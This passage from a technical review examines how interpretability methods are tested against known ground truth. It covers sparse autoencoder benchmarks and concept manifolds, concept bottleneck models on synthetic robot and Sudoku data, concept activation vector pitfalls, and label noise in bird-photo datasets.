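Matching Pursuit SAEs show that good reconstruction can be misleading. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The other SAEs explained less of the variance.

For example, suppose three features have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, and an input contains the first with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.8. The activation is $(1.48,0.64)$. Even with the correct dictionary, Matching Pursuit first selects feature 1 and gives it a strength of 1.48, which includes the part of feature 2 that points in the same direction. It then gives feature 2 a strength of 0.51. If a third latent is allowed, it selects feature 3 with a strength of 0.38. The reconstruction is now perfect,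 but feature 3 is absent from the input and the other two features have the wrong strengths.

SAEs have since closed the gap to the probes in the standard configuration. In Chanin's *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, ran experiments on the benchmark with occasional guidance and raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change added a second step to the encoder, in which the SAE subtracts its first reconstruction from the activation, encodes the remainder, adds 0.3 times the result to its first estimate, and selects the active latents again. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but recovered the features less well, as with Matching Pursuit. Claude also started training with more active latents and gradually reduced the number.

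A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different solution. Its main innovation is to switch off a latent if removing it would not hurt the reconstruction. This removed about a third of the active latents, which supports the idea that false firings explain part of the gap. The higher F1 also shows that 0.974 was not a ceiling. Unlike a linear probe, which predicts each feature separately, this method takes into account which other latents are active.

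The MCC is harder to raise. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, which gave it a perfect encoder, but the MCC was still only about 0.87. One reason is hedging, in which a latent's direction shifts towards related features that have no latent of their own. Suppose "animal" always occurs with exactly one of four equally common and strong children, none of which has a latent. The best direction for reconstruction is "animal" plus a quarter of each child, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true direction. The benchmark contains many such cases, because the 4,096 most frequent features include 1,696 parents but none of those parents' children. A latent can therefore fire at the right times and still have the wrong direction, and better training alone is unlikely to fix that with this loss.

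### Independent features

SAEs can miss most features even when the features have no hierarchy and the dictionary is large enough to hold them all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and matched the SAEs' settings to the data, including the number of latents. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A plain TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally frequent.

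Differences in frequency can make reconstruction look much better than recovery. For example, if a feature's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, the most frequent 9% of 3,200 features would account for about 72% of all firings. An SAE could then explain most of the variance by recovering only a small share of the features. An SAE for a language model may likewise reconstruct well and still miss most of the rare concepts, including those that someone is looking for.

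The near-perfect result for TopK also shows that superposition alone does not make recovery impossible. If the directions are random, a feature in this experiment has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, more than twice the 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. TopK found almost all the features anyway, as long as none was much rarer than the others.

### Why the two studies rank architectures differently

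Matryoshka SAEs were the best at recovering features in one study and among the worst in the other. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Number of latents | A quarter of the number of features | The same as the number of features |
| Relations between features | Trees, exclusion and weak correlations | None |
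| Frequencies | Power law | Equal in one setting, unequal in another |
| Measure of recovery | Average similarity of paired directions, and F1 | Share of the true features recovered |
| Best architecture | Matryoshka | TopK |

Nesting counteracts absorption, so it has little to offer when the features are independent, while the small inner groups are still short of latents.

The measures also capture different things. An SAE whose 4,096 latents exactly matched 4,096 of the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench would have an MCC of 1 but would have recovered only 25% of them. Dictionary width therefore affects both how easy a good score is to achieve and what it means.

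However, differences in the data cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which uses the closest match without requiring one-to-one pairs. Here, $k$ is the target number of active latents per input.

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
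|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so its first place here does not contradict their results. The results conflict on Matryoshka SAEs, which came last here. The difference in measures probably doesn't explain this. A latent's closest match is at least as similar as its partner in a one-to-one pairing, so MMCS should normally be at least as high as MCC. Yet the Matryoshka SAEs here had an MMCS of at most 0.375, compared with an MCC of 0.78 in the original study, so the two groups must have trained very different SAEs.

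Several training choices could account for this. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment, with values of $k$ on either side of the 34 features active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned training for the benchmark, adding a loss that revives dead latents (those that almost never fire) separately in each nested group. They also used groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes match the number of features on each of the top three levels of the hierarchy. Nobody could choose group sizes this way for a real model. The match is probably not essential, though, since Matryoshka SAEs also did best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used deeper trees with two children per node.

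Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's advantage an artefact of their simplified data, because TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored close to fully trained ones on activations from Gemma-2-2B. This inference is weak because, as they argue themselves, one cannot tell from such scores whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK's lead also persisted on SynthSAEBench, so it does not depend on the features being independent.

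### Is success here a minimum requirement?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed on the assumption that activations are sums of a few feature directions, and the benchmark's activations are built that way. If an SAE fails where its main assumption holds, we should not expect it to succeed on a language model, where the assumption may be false. Korznikov and colleagues similarly reason that more realistic data would only make the task harder.

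The argument is a reply to a common defence of SAEs, that they do badly on language models because concepts there are not single directions. SAEs also do badly when every concept is a single direction, so their failures can be explained without that claim. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the architectures and their training, not the assumption that concepts are single directions. This doesn't follow, because both could contribute to failures on real models.

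The argument also requires the artificial data to be no harder than real activations in any way that matters, which is doubtful for superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that an overlap of 0.15 is similar to what a billion random features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. In a model with 6,000 dimensions, ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.1. An SAE that fails on the benchmark because of overlap might therefore do better on a larger model. The generator also places directions at random, whereas a trained network could arrange them so that the most overlapping features rarely occur together.

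Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies are either, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. They therefore varied the settings, and Matryoshka SAEs usually remained the best at recovery and Matching Pursuit SAEs at reconstruction. But when the strength of each feature varied greatly between inputs, the standard SAE had the highest MCC, and F1 fell for every architecture because weak firings were hard to distinguish from overlap. This result and TopK's jump from 43% to 99.9% when frequencies became equal show that a failure under one configuration need not carry over to another.

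The benchmark also gives an SAE only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, although the classical uniqueness theorems assume that the dictionary has room for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are always too narrow, and that the problem is to recover clean features anyway. This is a good reason to test narrow SAEs, but it means the benchmark tests realistic conditions rather than the best case. Korznikov and colleagues provide some evidence about the best case, because three of their four architectures failed even with enough latents.

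A lower bound also can't show whether a method that passes will work on language models. In the first attempts to transfer the improved SAE to language models, the extra encoding step appeared to break the SAE at the weight that worked best on the benchmark. At lower weights, any effect was hard to distinguish from noise in the evaluation. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* says Claude probably optimised too closely for this one synthetic model, and proposes testing on several models with different properties.

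Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models. In both settings, for example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. These similarities make the benchmark more credible for studying such failures. They are weaker evidence that a new improvement will transfer to language models, because a generator that includes hierarchy, correlation and overlap can reproduce known problems without having the right amount of each.

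### Concepts that are not single directions

The benchmark leaves out concepts that vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week on a loop and colours on a curved surface. These shapes are manifolds, which look flat close up but may curve as a whole. Gradually moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to that of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

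A circle in a plane shows why this is a problem for a dictionary. Two directions at right angles can describe every point if negative codes are allowed. An SAE's codes are never negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach the whole circle, and it can use many more, each for a small arc. MCC has no meaning here because there is no single true direction for a latent to match.

To study this with known ground truth, Bhalla and colleagues built activations from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They measured how well a small group of latents could rebuild each one. As they allowed more latents to be active, they saw three kinds of result:

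- **Shattering:** Different latents cover different parts of the manifold, with little overlap.
- **Capture:** A small, fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold, like a set of coordinates.
- **Dilution:** Many latents overlap, and no small group is enough.

Capture was best with about four active latents and worse with fewer or more. On Llama, all five architectures that Bhalla and colleagues tested produced dilution, although the SAEs they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example in which one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single temperature manifold. Each latent's label is correct for its part of the manifold, but neither shows that the model represents temperature as a continuous quantity.

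Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs reflect this mismatch. For example, two training runs may divide the same circle into different arcs, so their latents differ even though both represent the circle correctly. If so, a low score for matching individual directions would not prove that the SAE had lost the concept. On the synthetic data, they could often recover the manifolds afterwards by grouping latents that fire together or exclude each other. They regard this as a workaround because latents that respond to several manifolds blur the groups.

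The lower-bound argument is therefore stronger for methods that look for single directions than for methods that look for groups of them. A method designed for manifolds could score badly on SynthSAEBench and still describe temperature well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add manifolds to their generator but note that evaluating SAEs on such data is hard. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) argues that no sparse linear dictionary can fit activations equally well at every layer if the activations lie on curved manifolds whose dimension changes between layers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies what the best dictionaries look like even when the data are not sums of sparse features.

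Manifolds may also affect how well an SAE recovers ordinary features. Suppose an SAE represents a circle with evenly spaced directions, and only the closest one fires at each point. With 8 latents, the average squared error is 5% of the squared length, and with 24 it is 0.6%. If the circle is common, using those 16 extra latents on it may reduce the loss more than using them on 16 rare features.

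In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allocates its latents among features. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, additional latents reduce the manifold's loss so slowly that the SAE keeps assigning more latents to it, and the share that find new features tends to zero as the SAE grows. In a simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

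This does not happen with every manifold. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, their SAEs soon stopped dividing the manifold, which left latents free for other features. The researchers could not determine which case applies to language models, because the true feature frequencies and manifold shapes are unknown.

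## Generated images, text and puzzles with known concepts

Artificial activations contain their features by construction, so they cannot show whether a network would learn those features from an input. To study this, researchers write a program that chooses the concepts, computes a label from them by a fixed rule, and generates an image or text. They then train a network to predict the label from the pixels or words. They know which concepts each input contains and which determine the label, but not how the network represents them.

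Knowing the rules that determine an image's class allows tests that concept labels alone do not. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses generated images with 16 abstract patterns, three classes and two rules per class. Researchers can therefore count how often an explanation names the right class but picks the wrong one of its two rules.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

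In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues present two generators for testing concept bottleneck models. Of the 123 papers they reviewed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete. When a model fails on such data, it is hard to tell whether the model or the labels are the cause.

In the first task, a model classifies pictures of fictional robots as Glorps or Drents. A robot has nine body parts with two values each, such as a round or square head. Feet are pointy or flat but come in ten subtypes, and hands come in six, which makes 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 different robots. The main rule gives each robot a score $s$ and turns it into a probability:

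$$s=6n+8p-3k-2q-16.5,\qquad P(\text{Glorp})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4.2s}}$$

Here $n$ counts how many of five features the robot has (closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears), and $p$, $k$ and $q$ are 1 if it has pointy feet, knees and elbows, respectively. A robot with three of the five features and no pointy feet, knees or elbows scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. The same robot with knees scores −1.5 and is almost certainly a Drent.

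The second task is to check completed Sudoku boards. A valid board contains each digit exactly once in every row, column and block. These 27 constraints are the concepts, and the label is their logical AND. The program makes invalid boards by corrupting valid ones, for example by swapping two numbers, then draws the boards with printed digits, handwritten digits and small pencil marks.

Researchers can change one property at a time. For robots, they can vary the rule, how often each robot appears, the resolution, and whether "feet" is one concept or ten. They can also present the robots as tables or as text, and can hide a concept by writing a caption that mentions only that the robot "has feet". For Sudoku, they can vary the board size, how legible the digits are, and the share of wrong training labels.

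The two tasks use different measures because they represent different uses. Robots stand for decision support, in which a person corrects concepts and the model predicts the label. Gain is the model's accuracy after these corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary black-box network. Sudoku stands for automation, in which the model may abstain on boards it is unsure about:

$$\text{WorkSaved}=\text{share of boards labelled}-\text{average share of concepts checked by a person}$$

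An ordinary CBM labelled 79.8% of boards without help. When a person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, it labelled 84.0%. Subtracting 2.1 points for the person's checks leaves 81.9% of the work saved.

### When the concept list is incomplete

Skirzyński and colleagues compared the ordinary CBM with three variants that also pass other information from the image to the label. The CEM represents each concept as one vector, while the ProbCBM uses a distribution over vectors. The energy-based ECBM predicts directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. The black-box network was 88% accurate.

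They gave the models different lists of concepts. The reference list has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy. The discovered list imitates what annotators might write after seeing only the training robots, which have six of the ten foot subtypes. It has a separate concept for each of these six subtypes but none for pointy feet in general. A third list uses the discovered concepts with labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table shows accuracy before and after a person corrects every concept on the robots selected for correction.

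| Model | Reference list | Discovered list | Labels from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% | 71.9% → 53.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 82.1% → 73.8% |
| ECBM | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% | 83.8% → 72.9% |

With the reference list, the CBM had a gain of about 4 points. It had little room to do better, because elbows affect the label but are not on the list. If all robots are equally common, a predictor that knows only the seven concepts can reach at most about 93% accuracy under the rule.

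With the discovered list, the CBM stayed about 2 points below the black box because 40% of the test robots have unfamiliar feet. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly "absent", whether the feet are pointy or flat, so a person has nothing to correct. The fully corrected CBM was right on 77% of these robots and on 92% of the others.

The variants could in principle have recovered the missing concept from the image, but none of them beat the black box. The CEM encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat almost perfectly, while probes trained on familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

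The ProbCBM failed because it corrects a concept by replacing the concept's vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and it trains these two vectors to match its concept detector. The detector cannot recognise knees in 32-by-32-pixel pictures, so the two vectors for knees are nearly identical and a correction changes almost nothing. The effect was clearer under a second rule, where only robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees are Drents. The ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp, which is right 87.5% of the time, and correcting one concept did not change its accuracy. The same correction raised the ordinary CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%.

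Learning the incomplete concepts worsened the ECBM's encoding of the image. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the model without the concept terms in its loss, its accuracy before corrections rose by 8 points.

### Corrections that reduce accuracy

When CLIP supplied the concept labels, replacing the CBM's predicted concepts with their true values reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues instead rounded the model's own predictions to "present" or "absent", which left its answer about each concept unchanged. Averaged over different numbers of corrections, rounding reduced accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 points, while true labels reduced it by 14.7 points. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the unrounded values, through which the model had leaked information about the label. The automatic labels also contributed to the drop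 in accuracy.

The problem also occurred on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% for a CBM with automatic labels, but raised it from 39.6% to 70.6% for a CBM with human labels. These figures come from a single training run, but the differences are large.

Corrections can also fail because of who makes them, and a corrector's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the corrections will help. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of concept questions correctly. The expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the improvement from perfect corrections, but the language model's gave only 11%. The expert made errors equally often on every concept, whereas the language model was at chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping their answers on knees alone reversed the result. With the reference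 list and one correction per robot, the swap lowered the CBM's accuracy from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert's corrections and raised it from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model's.

A mistaken assumption about the rule can have a similar effect. Knees count against being a Glorp, but Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the label predictor from giving them a negative weight, as a practitioner might if knees seemed irrelevant. This improved accuracy before corrections, because the predictor ignored a concept whose detector was no better than guessing. But correcting every concept raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. An ordinary accuracy check would probably not have revealed the problem, since accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%.

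### Many small errors on one board

In the Sudoku task, one wrong concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid. If each of $m$ concepts is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the probability of misjudging a valid board is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If each of 27 concept detectors has a 1% error rate, the chance that at least one errs on a valid board is 1 − 0.99²⁷ = 0.24, so about 24% of valid boards would be misjudged. A 16 × 16 board has 48 concepts, which raises the figure to 38%. Invalid boards would be misjudged less often because they violate at least two constraints, and the detectors would have to miss all of them.

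Detector errors tend to occur together, because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block on the same board. At 50 pixels per cell, the CBM's detectors had an error rate of 2.5%. The formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts at least one error on half of all boards at that rate, but the actual share was 25%. At 10 pixels per cell, the error rate was 7.7%, and 59% of boards had an error instead of the predicted 89%. The work saved without any checks fell from 79.8% to 58.8%. Poor images caused the errors, and the AND rule let a single error change the result for the whole board.

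Additional checks can also reduce the work saved. At 50 pixels, checking every concept instead of at most three raised the share of boards that the CBM labelled from 84.0% to 88.5%, but reduced the work saved from 81.9% to 74.5%. This happened because the label predictor had learned only an approximation of AND. Even when given the true concepts, it assigned boards with two violated constraints an average probability of 0.89 of being valid. As a result, 42% of the boards on which the CBM abstained stayed unresolved even with every concept correct. The CEM's predictor was less prone to this error, and its work saved rose to 86.1%. Programming the rule instead of learning it avoids this failure, since a person who has checked all 27 constraints already knows the answer. In another experiment, a CBM with the true rule was unaffected when 30% of the training labels were wrong, while the learned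 rule lost about 5 points of accuracy and the black box lost about 20.

The black box labelled only 2.6% of boards at the required accuracy of 99%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that concept models do better because they split the task into detecting constraints and combining them. But the concept models also received 27 concept labels for each of the 600 training boards, and their detectors already grouped the cells into rows, columns and blocks. The black box received one label per board and had no built-in groups. The comparison therefore does not show how much the bottleneck contributes. The results also depend on the accuracy target, since at 90% every concept model labelled at least 98% of the clearer boards without help.

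### Three ways a CAV can mislead

The robot and Sudoku benchmarks test models built to contain named concepts, whereas *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tests concept activation vectors in ordinary networks. Its data set, Elements, contains pictures of several objects that vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. A class might be "contains a striped triangle", which a network cannot recognise by looking for stripes and triangles separately, because they may belong to different objects. Each picture takes 0.004 seconds to generate, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older collection of rendered 3D shapes, so building many versions of the data is practical.

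The first test asks whether CAVs from different layers have the same effect. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2=f(a_1)$. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1+v_1)=a_2+v_2$$

Nicolson and colleagues show that this is possible only if $f$ has a special form, such as a linear function. The ReLU function does not have such a form. Moving its input from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1, but moving it from −2 to −1 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v_2$ fits both cases. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, even a vector optimised for consistency left an error.

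TCAV scores can therefore depend on the chosen layer. For the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compute the share of layers in which the score is above that of random CAVs. Their consistency score is 1 if the result is the same in all layers, 0 if the layers are evenly split, and 0.5 if one layer out of four differs from the rest. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet, but 23% of the individual consistency scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

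The second test measures whether a CAV also represents other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on data in which the properties "red" and "triangle" were unrelated, one on data in which only triangles could be red, and one on data in which the two properties always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the association grew stronger, and when the properties always occurred together, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue".

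In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is not part of the rule. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test pictures, so Nicolson and colleagues doubt that it used colour and call the score misleading. But every red striped object in these data is a triangle, so the network could have used colour as additional evidence without making errors. Pictures of red striped squares would test this directly.

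The third test concerns position. In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a part $v_{h,w}$ for each row $h$ and column $w$, and the length $\|v_{h,w}\|$ measures how much that position can contribute to the TCAV score. When all the examples of "striped" had stripes on the left, the CAV was near zero on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of those for the right often did not differ from the scores of random CAVs. These results correctly show that the network's response depends on position. But if the examples happen to have stripes on only one side, a CAV labelled "striped" tests for stripes in only part of the image.

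Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts and plotting the CAVs' lengths by position. When they did this on a skin cancer classifier, TCAV scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers and matched what doctors would expect. However, CAVs trained against random pictures were only 50–65% accurate. Using pictures without the concept as negative examples raised this to 60–75%, but then opposites such as "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels often had the most similar CAVs, probably because they shared the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret either set of scores, so TCAV scores can evidently be plausible and consistent even when the CAVs do not represent their concepts.

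### Finding planted concepts without labels

Generated images can also test methods that find concepts without being told what to look for. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used pictures of simple shapes and counted how many of the true concepts people could recognise in the method's results. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) also used synthetic shapes and found that one learned concept usually covered several shapes.

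A discovered concept that is active on the same pictures as "triangle" may still respond to something else in them. In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) therefore label every pixel that belongs to a planted pattern. Their method describes each pixel by its activations in several layers, clusters the descriptions into concepts and computes how strongly each concept affects the prediction. To evaluate the method without anyone inspecting the pictures, they measure how close each concept's regions are to those of each pattern. Representation correctness measures whether the concepts match the patterns, and importance correctness measures whether the method gives high importance to the patterns that determine the class. ECLAD did better than earlier methods on importance and about as well on representation.

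Representation and importance scores can rank methods in opposite ways. *CENDRe* (2026) compares methods on time series with planted patterns. On one family of nine data sets, the time-series version of ECLAD had the best representation score, at 0.74, but the worst importance score, at 0.56. A variant of CENDRe scored 0.11 lower on representation but had the best importance score, at 0.86.

Importance scores assume that the network uses the planted patterns, which it may not. In one data set from *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025), a pattern appears only in the first of two classes. A network could detect either the pattern or an uninterrupted background, so the test counts both as correct. A related problem is that a method may favor concept names that fit the images but differ from the expected ones. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large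 multimodal models* (2026), a method tested on striped and solid rectangles ranked "bars" and "cube" highest and did not rank "striped" and "solid" as important.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, use more realistic objects and networks that had already been trained on other images. For each of twelve themes, such as gems or birds, they took between 9 and 20 objects made with an image generator and created 4,000 collages of four different objects. They passed these through four vision networks and trained SAEs and other dictionaries on the activations, with exactly as many latents as objects. For object $j$, the score is the accuracy of the best single latent $i$ with the best threshold $\lambda$:

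$$\mathrm{Accuracy}_j=\max_{i,\lambda}P\big((z_i>\lambda)=y_j\big)$$

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Standard SAE | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

An archetypal SAE requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which prevents directions from drifting away from the data. A relaxed version allows small deviations and scored almost as well on the collages. On ordinary photographs, it reconstructed 89.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 89.5% for a TopK SAE, but was much more stable between training runs (a stability score of 0.93, compared with 0.54).

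The other methods' scores are less impressive than they look, and the archetypal SAE's lead is larger, because even a latent that never fires can have high accuracy. Each collage contains four of $c$ objects, so if all objects are equally common, such a latent has an accuracy of $1-4/c$. This baseline is 0.56 for 9 objects, 0.75 for 16 and 0.80 for 20. With 16 objects, a score of 0.81 is only about a quarter of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, while 0.95 is four fifths of the way.

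The benchmark also assumes that each object is one concept in the network. A network might represent a ruby as "red" plus "faceted" and reuse those concepts for other gems. A dictionary that found these concepts would describe the network correctly but score badly, because no single latent would detect the ruby.

### What simple scenes leave out

Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks for diagnosing models, not ranking them, and warn that absolute accuracies may be higher than on real tasks. They expect a failure on a benchmark to recur on a real task that shares its cause. For example, a form that is valid only if many fields are correct has the same AND structure as a Sudoku board. The argument is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing the structure of the real task, which is much harder for a medical diagnosis than for a form.

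Concepts are also easier in simple scenes than in photographs. If a robot has antennae, they are always visible, whereas a bird's tail may be out of view in a photograph, and people may disagree about whether its wings are grey or brown. The robots' parts form no hierarchy apart from the foot and hand subtypes. The generator can also combine the parts freely, while the colours of a bird's wings and tail tend to be related.

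A generated picture also contains few cues that its programmer did not plan. The robots' colours carry no information about the label, so using them does not help a network predict it. Photographs contain backgrounds, lighting and camera artefacts that may correlate with the label without anyone noticing. A method can therefore pass every test on generated pictures and still miss the most important cue in photographs.

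## Human-labelled photographs and edits of a single attribute

Unlike generated scenes, photographs come without a record of the concepts in them, so people have to label them. Researchers can use these labels to show that a unit, direction or latent tends to be active when a concept is present, but not to tell whether it responds to the concept itself or to something that usually accompanies it. To separate the two, they change one attribute of a picture and try to keep everything else the same.

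### What a label on a bird certifies

Much of this work uses CUB, the dataset of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used to train their bottleneck models. For each of its 11,788 pictures, a single paid annotator recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. Because these labels are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each of the 200 species and kept 112 attributes. Every picture of a species therefore has the same labels, even if the bird's legs are hidden.

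Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The labels agree on about 82% of picture-concept pairs, and on only 84% when the annotator was most certain, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the disagreement. Some disagreements occur because the relevant part of the bird isn't visible, others because the vote hides differences between males and females or because the annotator made a mistake.

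This makes concept accuracy on CUB hard to interpret. A model that recognises the species could score 100% by looking up the species' labels, without examining any of the concepts, while one that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score 82%.

The labels also contain too little information to explain how well concept models recognise species. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the annotators' labels, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. A network might legitimately exceed 37.5% by detecting shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits. But when they limited a network to small patches of the picture, a probe's accuracy at identifying species from the network's concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the extra information had therefore come from outside the patch. Even the patch-based scores for wings and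 tails often relied on the head, which can predict the wing label well if every picture of a species has the same one.

Label errors can also damage the model under test. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrupting 10% of the CUB training labels reduced accuracy by 16.6%, and corrupting 30% reduced it by 51%. Errors in the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as errors in both concept and species labels.

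### The choice of labelled pictures

Even when labels are accurate, the explanation of a network depends on which labelled pictures are used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two parts of the Broden collection, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units they labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other, so these units were not simply detecting both concepts.

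Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. The CAVs separated pictures with the concept from those without it well, averaging an AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where unrelated directions would average zero. The network may still represent these concepts consistently, since many directions can separate the same pictures. Even so, a CAV labelled "rock" may describe what distinguishes rocks in one collection rather than rocks in general. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures, so the two collections present them against different alternatives.

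Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, and choosing concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. One method explained "bathroom" with "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts, all harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers, it probably does not recognise bathrooms by first detecting showers. But a concept can appear hard to learn because its labels are poor.

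People find the labelling itself difficult. In a study of 125 people by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 72% of the labelled concepts in a picture when they had to judge 8 concepts, but only 57% when they had to judge 32. CUB has far more concepts than this, with 312 attributes.

### Whether an important concept is present, and where

An explanation can fail a simple check if it names a concept that is not in the picture. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, tested this on post-hoc CBMs. These models start from an ordinary trained network, measure its activation along one CAV per concept, and train a linear classifier on the results. The importance of a concept is its value multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. If $q_1,\dots,q_l$ are the $l$ most important concepts for a picture,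 the concept existence metric is the share of them that the labels mark as present:

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\mathbf 1[q_j\text{ is present}]$$

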